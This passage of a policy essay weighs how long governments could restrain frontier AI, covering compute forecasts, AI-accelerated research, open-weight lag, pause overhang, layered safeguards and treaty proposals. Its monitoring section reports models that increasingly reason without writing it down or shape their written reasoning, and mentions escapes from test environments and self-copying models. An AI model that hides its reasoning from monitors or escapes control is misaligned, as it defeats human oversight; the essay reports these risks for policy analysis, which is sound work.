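The forecast also rests on the assumption that compute, not researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out an intelligence explosion on existing chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to the equation, which shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption.

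Suppose that better algorithms contribute as much to progress as larger training runs, and that labour matters as much as experiments in finding them. If a limit halves the growth of both compute and labour, progress is half as fast. But if it halves only the growth of compute, and AI researchers double the growth of labour, progress continues at 88% of its old speed.

### How governments could lose the option

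Barnett describes fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training | Training works across scattered sites; research restrictions fail | – |
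| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run and copy itself | – | – |
| Politics | – | Society comes to depend on AI and supports its development; power spreads to more countries | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats against violators lack credibility |

The irreversible developments all concern knowledge or software. Governments could in principle buy back chips, but nobody can make researchers forget a better training method. Slowing research would prevent more of these developments but would not reverse those that have already happened.

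The most important change would come when someone first trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett uses the term for models that could cause a catastrophe directly and for those that could do much of the work of building one that could. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, so inspectors can concentrate on large data centres until a catastrophically dangerous model exists. After that, they would have to watch every small group of chips able to run it.

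Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because ordinary training leaves many copies and inspectors could miss some. A dangerous model that could spread by itself would be even worse. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers stopping such a model by shutting down the internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere, but even these measures might fail because some data centres are shielded.

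Several of the political obstacles are easier to remove than the technical ones. A frightened government can agree within weeks to inspections it had refused, but by then the technical means of restraint may be gone. The obstacles also make each other worse. As chips spread and algorithms improve, inspections have to become more intrusive, which gives states more reason to refuse them.

Barnett warns that nobody could recognise the point of no return in advance. No one knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, with steps such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report their models' abilities. Uncertainty is a good reason to take these steps, which would do relatively little harm if the danger turned out to be remote, but a weaker one for an immediate halt, which would do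 a lot of harm from the first day.

### The pace of progress in 2026

Much of the new evidence concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

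OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, connects these numbers with abilities. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics that earlier models had not solved, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take five to six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old rate.

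This does not mean that *a* has risen sevenfold, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. However, Pachocki thinks that AI could bring many pretraining advances in quick succession as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

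METR's study of Anthropic bears more directly on AI's role in research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. AI may account for 80% of the acceleration, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, though METR calls that figure uncertain. The article also says METR was convinced that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

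This evidence counts against the assumption behind the compute-slowdown forecasts, at least for a company with strong models of its own. If the doubling of speed applies fully to algorithmic progress, two years of improvement happen in one, so the necessary compute falls ninefold a year instead of threefold. The 7.8 years in the simple model then shrink to 3.9, and the 2.1 years for an outside state shrink to about one.

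The trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from has also steepened. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary of METR's 2026 update, reports that the time horizon of recent models doubles about every three and a half months. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures show faster progress from about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

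Tests may exaggerate how much AI can do in ordinary research, because real work is messier than a test that a computer can mark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed in four out of five attempts inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied.

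Even so, AI already does much of the research at the leading companies. Inc. Russia reported that Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote to the prime minister on 30 November about the speed of this change. The institute acknowledged that shortages of compute or data could still slow progress.

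It now looks optimistic for negotiators to assume that the compute requirement falls only threefold each year. No one has shown that the rate is close to sixtyfold, but a treaty whose limits are safe only at the threefold rate could be out of date before its members ratify it.

### The lag of open-weight models

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives another measure of the time available, because a government cannot recall open-weight models once they are released. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

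Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at four months overall in May 2026 and at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, intentionally or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate for abilities that matter in practice.

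If a company trains a dangerous model and open-weight models keep trailing the frontier as they have in the past, anyone will be able to download something similar within three to ten months. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. These lags are much shorter than most of the periods in the simple model, which assumes that the leading developers have stopped. If they have not, the lag of open-weight models is the more relevant number, and limits on hidden sites hardly affect it.

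The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to up to nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and American developers have improved their defences against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. National measures can therefore gain a few months without a treaty.

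### Monitoring becomes harder

The controllable period could shorten even if governments kept every means of restraining development. Companies now often use one AI system to monitor another. The monitor reads the other system's actions and written reasoning, and blocks harmful actions before they take effect. A system is monitorable to the extent that such a monitor would catch it doing something wrong.

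In its tests of new models, AISI has tracked the properties that make this possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledged that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when asked to.

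Kaplan also thinks that developers can still detect specific misconduct, such as an escape from a test environment, if they make the monitoring models stronger as well. That may work for some time. But the institute's finding means that a year of unrestrained progress brings dangerous abilities closer and weakens one of the main tools for controlling them. A pause at the frontier would stop that weakening too, since an existing model does not become harder to read unless someone retrains it.

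### Whether a pause stores up a later jump

Critics of a pause object that it would only postpone progress and then release it all at once. Chips would accumulate and researchers would have new ideas during the pause. When it ended, developers could make years of progress in weeks, with less time to notice problems at each stage.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written in the GPT-4 era, shows that the overhang objection holds only if two conditions are met. The limits must end suddenly or someone must evade them, and developers must then be able to catch up to where they would have been without the limits.

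Suppose a dangerous system is three years away and governments impose a two-year pause. If developers catch up completely when the pause ends, the system still arrives in year three, so the pause gains no time and causes a sudden jump in progress in year two. If they resume at the old speed, it arrives in year five. If they recover half of the lost progress at once, it arrives in year four, so the pause gains one year, with a smaller jump.

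AI Impacts expects developers to catch up only partly after a pause. They learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and new models bring in revenue, data and staff that speed up the next ones. A pause interrupts all of this, so developers should be able to make up quickly only part of the progress they missed.

OpenAI's recent history may be a case of nearly complete catch-up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to a larger stock of chips. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

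If gw is right, stored progress is a more serious problem than AI Impacts expected. But the company could still do research and buy chips during those years, and its models kept improving through later stages of training. The case is therefore much more like a limit on pretraining alone than a halt that also covers research and chip production.

Pachocki's current proposal has the same weakness. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of pretraining loss that nobody will pass until monitoring has reached a definite milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Lorica (2026) explains two of them in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and they could use the wait to find better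 training methods.

The first effect could be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3.

Governments can reduce the danger of a jump by raising the ceiling a little each year instead of setting a date on which the limits expire. Stored progress is then released gradually rather than all at once. This helps only if the ceiling stays in force. A court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a shock from abroad, and a sudden release is most likely in these cases.

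### Whether a pause favours those outside it

A pause also reduces its members' lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects that do not slow down. If they slow down more than that, China pulls ahead. By this reasoning, with Chinese projects three to nine months behind, the United States could stop for less than a year without losing its lead.

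Qian, a researcher who studies AI in China, doubts that the American government would ever use that time. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that fears about China depend less on China's measured capabilities than on its ambitions, its resources and impressive examples that people mistake for a lead. More export controls may widen the American lead without making officials feel secure enough to slow down.

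Qian's argument explains why a lead goes unused, but it does not show that using it to slow down is safe. A company that pauses alone risks losing its position. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had slowed the growth of its training, suspended reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta's faster pace. OpenAI was still among the leaders in December, so a short pause need not be ruinous. However, two weeks is much shorter than even the lowest estimates of China's lag.

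The loss may be smaller than Amodei's rule implies. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese developers have made much of their progress through distillation, though several of the developers deny it. If the belief is right, Chinese developers would slow down when the leaders stopped releasing better models to learn from. A six-month lead could then allow a pause of more than six months. Nobody knows how much longer, and a government that feared falling behind would be unlikely to rely on the extra time.

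A pause that includes China removes most of the problem, because the countries left outside are further behind. Those countries would still narrow the gap every month, so within the two years in Scher and colleagues' estimate, the agreement would have to bring them in or keep them from obtaining large numbers of chips.

### Whether the time would be used

A delay has little value if safety research makes no progress in the meantime. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk greatly but still not be enough, so their draft allows for decades. They also expect governments to need years to deal with concentrated power, misuse and unemployment, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

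If researchers have a 10% chance in each year of a pause of finding a reliable way to keep superintelligence under control, a two-year pause has a 19% chance of success and a 7.8-year pause has a 56% chance. If the yearly chance is only 2%, because researchers work less hard or the problem is harder, the longer pause succeeds about 15% of the time, less than the 19% for two years at the higher rate. Governments that negotiate a longer pause without funding the research may therefore gain very little.

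The best argument that a pause wastes time is that safety researchers need stronger AI to assist them. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AI systems that can do research may be too weak to solve the safety problem, and that any system strong enough to solve it might already be too dangerous to trust. Researchers also have plenty to do with today's models, which AISI already finds increasingly hard to monitor.

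Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, proposes a more modest use for the time. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues for slowing down now, until the world has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. This does not depend on a breakthrough in alignment, and governments already know roughly how to train inspectors and register chips. In the simple model, if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, each tenfold cut in the uncontrolled supply makes the limits last 2.1 years longer. If the requirement falls sixtyfold a year, the same cut adds less than seven months.

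## How several incomplete measures work together

Governments could take many steps short of a finished treaty or a world authority. The Indian Express proposes combining several: binding national laws where frontier laboratories operate, agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing, mandatory incident reporting across borders, a scientific body to establish shared facts, and nuclear-style inspections for only the most capable systems. Each measure has gaps, and the hope is that the others will catch the threats it misses.

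Engineers call the combined use of several incomplete safeguards defence in depth. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and nuclear weapon design all rely on some version of it, and major accidents happen when something gets through every layer of protection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together greatly reduce infections although none is fully effective.

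### Seven layers

| Layer | Danger it addresses | Who must take part | What it still does if the others fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing and testing | A careless developer releases a dangerous model | Each state with frontier developers, or with a market they need | Restrains companies under that state's law |
| Security for model weights | Thieves or spies copy a dangerous model | Developers, with help from their governments | Keeps the model in fewer hands |
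| Chip export controls | New or hostile programmes catch up | The few countries that supply advanced chips | Slows outsiders without their consent |
| Incident reporting and hotlines | A government mistakes an accident for an attack | Companies and rival governments | Limits the damage after an accident |
| Shared test standards | Developers move to the most lenient country | Testing bodies in the main AI countries | Lets governments compare their own results |
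| Limits on the largest training runs | Someone builds a system nobody can control | At least the United States and China | Delays such a system even if tests would miss the danger |
| Defences in society | People misuse a model that is already available | Hospitals, software makers, laboratory suppliers and others in every country | Reduces the harm after a dangerous model has spread |

Only some of the seven layers apply to any one danger. A hotline cannot stop a company from training an uncontrollable system, and a limit on training does nothing about a model that people can already download. The relevant layers against a terrorist who wants help designing a pathogen are testing, security for model weights and defences in society, such as controls on laboratory equipment and reagents. Protection against a superintelligence depends on layers that act before it exists, mainly licensing and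 training limits, both supported by chip controls.

The layers also need different amounts of diplomacy. A state can license its own companies, help them protect their models and prepare its hospitals without other countries' agreement, but training limits achieve little unless both leading powers accept them.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose three layers could each stop a particular threat, and each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

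Whether the measures fail independently matters more than how many there are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example with ten methods of making AI systems safe, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten methods would fail together in one case in ten billion. If the methods always failed together, the risk would be 10%, the same as with one method.

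Real layers lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a single cause that defeats all three layers, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance of joint failure is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%.

The common cause raises the share of threats that get through from about one in 125 to about one in nine. The table shows the effect different improvements would have.

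| Three layers that each fail 20% of the time, with a 10% common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.7% |
| Add a fourth layer like the others | 10.1% |
| Halve the failure rate of every layer | 10.1% |
| Halve the chance of the common cause | 5.8% |
| Replace one layer with one that fails 40% of the time but that the common cause does not affect | 5.4% |

Once most of the risk comes from a common cause, adding or improving layers hardly reduces it. In the last row, replacing a good layer with one that fails twice as often still cuts the total risk by half. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for research, where a method with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

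Nobody has measured the failure rate of an AI hotline or a licensing law, so these percentages are only illustrative. The calculation also treats each layer as either working or failing, but a chip control that lets some chips through may still delay development by some months.

### What could defeat several layers at once

A serious conflict between the United States and China would probably end the hotline, the shared standards and any training limits together. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it only in November 2023, and they used it little afterwards. A conflict would also give each government a reason to hurry its own laboratories, which would weaken national testing, but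 security for model weights might well become stricter.

AI that automates its own research would defeat the measures that depend on gradual change. Testers look for abilities they already know about, and a compute limit based on last year's algorithms may permit a dangerous system built with newer ones. Legislators and treaty bodies need months to change a rule. Dung and Mai include abrupt jumps in capability among the conditions under which many alignment methods could fail together, and such jumps could also cause many regulatory measures to fail together.

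The release of a dangerous open-weight model would bypass most of the remaining layers. Licensing would have failed, the weights would no longer be secret, and training limits and chip controls would do little, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Defences in society would still apply, though they are probably weak. They come closest to the layer in the table's last row, which is a good reason to fund them early. They would be little use against a system that could outwit the people running them.

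Another cause on Dung and Mai's list is unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. In the United States, the same administration grants chip export licences, talks to Beijing and decides how strictly to apply federal rules. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated can weaken all three at once. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Laws made in Brussels or Sacramento therefore add some protection simply because different people control them.

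### What existed by December 2026

By December 2026, chip controls and some testing and reporting rules had legal force. The US-China hotline and shared test standards were agreements in principle, and limits on the largest training runs had only been proposed.

The European Union has gone furthest with national-style regulation. Since 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including loss of control. The office can also order a company to withdraw a model (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

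On 29 August the office sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about how developers protect their models and use outside evaluators, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These requests are the closest thing to public oversight of model-weight security, which otherwise depends mostly on the companies. The office has few staff for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

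In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have their own safety laws for frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would replace these laws with national duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent review. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if a catastrophic risk were imminent. On 4 December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported no clear consensus in Congress on which of the competing ideas would become law.

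For now, American companies have the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord's internal checks, outside audits and board oversight could all fail for the same reason, because the company sets up all three. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

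Chip controls are the oldest layer, and the US has both loosened and tightened them. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is close to the highest estimate of how many chips smugglers had brought into China by 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department tightened the rules again and put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist.

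The hotline still has no definition of an incident. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asks whether the hotline would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Governments often hear about incidents late, even from friendly companies. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international network that would look for such incidents in public data, without relying on the developers.

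Trust between the American and Chinese governments is low. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the output of American models on a large scale, and Beijing called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Securing model weights does not prevent this kind of copying, known as distillation.

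### Building up in stages

The strict treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted could emerge from weaker measures. An appendix sketches how this might happen in six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and do not specifically recommend.

1. **Foundations.** The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and researching verification.
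2. **Communication.** They open secure channels, confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems and data centres to each other once a year, and give notice of major training runs.
3. **Commitments.** They negotiate limits on training and test the inspection methods on each other.
4. **Agreement.** The treaty takes effect and other countries join.
5. **Preparation.** Governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
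6. **Superintelligence.** The world builds it once those problems are solved.

Each of the early stages is useful even if the next one fails. A government that knows where a rival's data centres are and has a working channel to its officials is better off even without a treaty. By December 2026 the two countries had parts of stages one and two: a 2024 agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command, and the promised incident channel. They had not agreed to announce training runs or to describe their systems to each other.

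The weakness of the sequence is that training continues without limits through the first three stages. If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 during three years of confidence-building, before any limit applied. Negotiators would have to move quickly or set much lower limits than they first planned.

In a rough research note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes that the United States promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when an intelligence explosion appears to be starting. A panel of leading experts would decide when that point had been reached, guided by technical benchmarks. During the month, a convention would draft treaties on AI and on the problems that very fast progress would bring, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space, and threats to democracy once machines can replace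 soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though the United States would probably still have the final say.

A definite threshold would give politicians a clear point at which to act, which gradual progress never does. Delegates would also understand the danger better than they do now and could use more capable AI to help them deliberate. The United States would still lead after a month's delay if Chinese developers are at least three months behind. The delay might also persuade rivals not to steal the model or attack the project.

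MacAskill lists many objections to his own proposal. If AI improved over days or weeks, the convention would start too late. The frontrunner might see no reason to pause, or might ignore the treaties once it had overwhelming power. He replies that political leaders would be uneasy about an upheaval that could remove them too, and that the treaties could include means of enforcement, such as a joint project for further development. He thinks the best alternative is to regulate the main issues immediately, and that a planned convention would also encourage that work.

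The threshold may be the hardest part to settle. A commenter on the note worried that governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for an explosion that never came, or that the panel might declare one too early. AI already does much of the research at the leading companies, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether the threshold has already been crossed.

The two plans complement each other. The convention needs a way to confirm that other countries have paused, and one month is far too short to develop one. The first three stages of the longer plan would provide the channels, chip records and tested inspections. The convention would give those stages the deadline they lack.

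### Whether weak regimes grow stronger

Some partial regimes have grown a great deal. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began as a limited deal on tariffs, and in 1994 its members incorporated its rules into the new World Trade Organization. Members of the Montreal Protocol repeatedly tightened its controls, and the IAEA gained stronger inspection powers after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered. MacAskill observes that treaties on specific matters have done much better than the League of Nations or the UN.

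Other regimes stayed weak. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have met about every five years since it took effect in 1975, but have added only non-binding measures to build confidence. The UN's work on cyber security produced voluntary norms in 2015, then deadlocked, and in 2018 split into a Russian-sponsored group and an American-backed one. Both groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021. The UN now has a permanent body on cyber security, but the norms are still not binding.

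A partial measure can also take the place of a stronger one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The ban ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and this removed much of the pressure for a complete ban. The superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Countries adopted a complete ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

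Regimes also do not always last. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles had no expiry date, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. The EU has already postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

These few cases suggest that regimes tend to grow when members benefit from tightening them and can do so without unanimity. Security agreements have stalled more often, and limits on AI look more like security agreements than tariff agreements. The IAEA is the most relevant exception for AI, as its powers grew after a failure that frightened its members.

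The history of US-China talks on AI fits that exception. Officials met in Switzerland in 2024, and the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap. The agreement on nuclear command followed that November, but the new Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived them in 2026. The earlier meetings may have made it easier to resume, but fear was a bigger reason for resuming than any trust the two sides had built.

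### Partial measures or a prohibition

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks most of these measures miss the main danger. He argues in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that testing and export controls rest on the view that AI is a powerful weapon that people hold, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he adds that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and prevent it elsewhere through bilateral agreements, control over chips and credible deterrence. He does not want a global regulator, and would leave other AI development alone.

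A British bill on these lines appeared in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister to support it, but that the government said it was not the right approach. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban. His definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance, so his ban would cover systems well short of the vastly superior ones that Miotti describes.

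Slowing down would have some value if researchers had any chance of using the time to learn how to control stronger systems. Miotti's argument is stronger if alignment turns out to be practically unsolvable, because a delay would then only postpone the disaster.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also wants to prevent superintelligence, but mostly by combining familiar measures. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that developers account for the compute they use, with caps on compute for both training and running AI, and that they be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Safety requirements would become stricter as systems became more dangerous. In September 2026 Aguirre added that countries should close their markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. On this view, oversight and liability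 can start immediately, as long as they lead to a firm ceiling.

A prohibition would also need the other layers, because it can fail like any other measure. It requires chip tracking to find hidden training, security to keep existing models from spreading, and a channel for governments to explain suspicious events. It may also require force. The draft by Scher and colleagues authorises members, as a last resort, to sabotage AI projects, seize chips or destroy data centres, even in countries that never joined, and asks the others not to retaliate. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. Governments that hesitate over a hotline are unlikely to accept such terms soon. In November, The Straits Times reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable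 future.

That political obstacle is the best argument for partial measures. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said on a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. The Indian Express similarly argues that norms without enforcement give officials a common language and the habit of consulting each other. Irreplaceable, a new American campaign group, takes a middle position. It wants a halt to all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, partly to give Congress time to write good laws.

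Other critics fear that the layers will last too long and reach too far. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that if Congress turned the White House accord into law, the six companies that signed it would have written rules they already meet, while smaller firms and open-weight developers would have to pay to catch up. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* accepts government standards and testing for powerful systems, but warns that a ban could block tools people need to fight pandemics and other disasters. Opponents of global regulation also argue that temporary international controls could become permanent, even if the danger turned out to be small.

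Past experience supports this fear more for domestic rules than for international ones. International security regimes have stalled or collapsed more often than they have turned into global control, and the United States has loosened its chip rules as well as tightened them. Domestic rules that protect established firms are easier to keep in place because those firms will lobby for them. Legislators could reduce that risk by applying the strictest duties only to the largest training runs and requiring a new vote to renew them.

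One clause determines whether the FRONTIER Act adds to state safety laws or weakens them. As introduced, the bill would have overridden those laws, so a weak federal standard could have replaced stronger ones. In November, Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was revising it to override only less stringent state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The revised bill would set a modest federal standard while letting states be stricter, and its audits would provide evidence needed for any later ban on self-improving AI.
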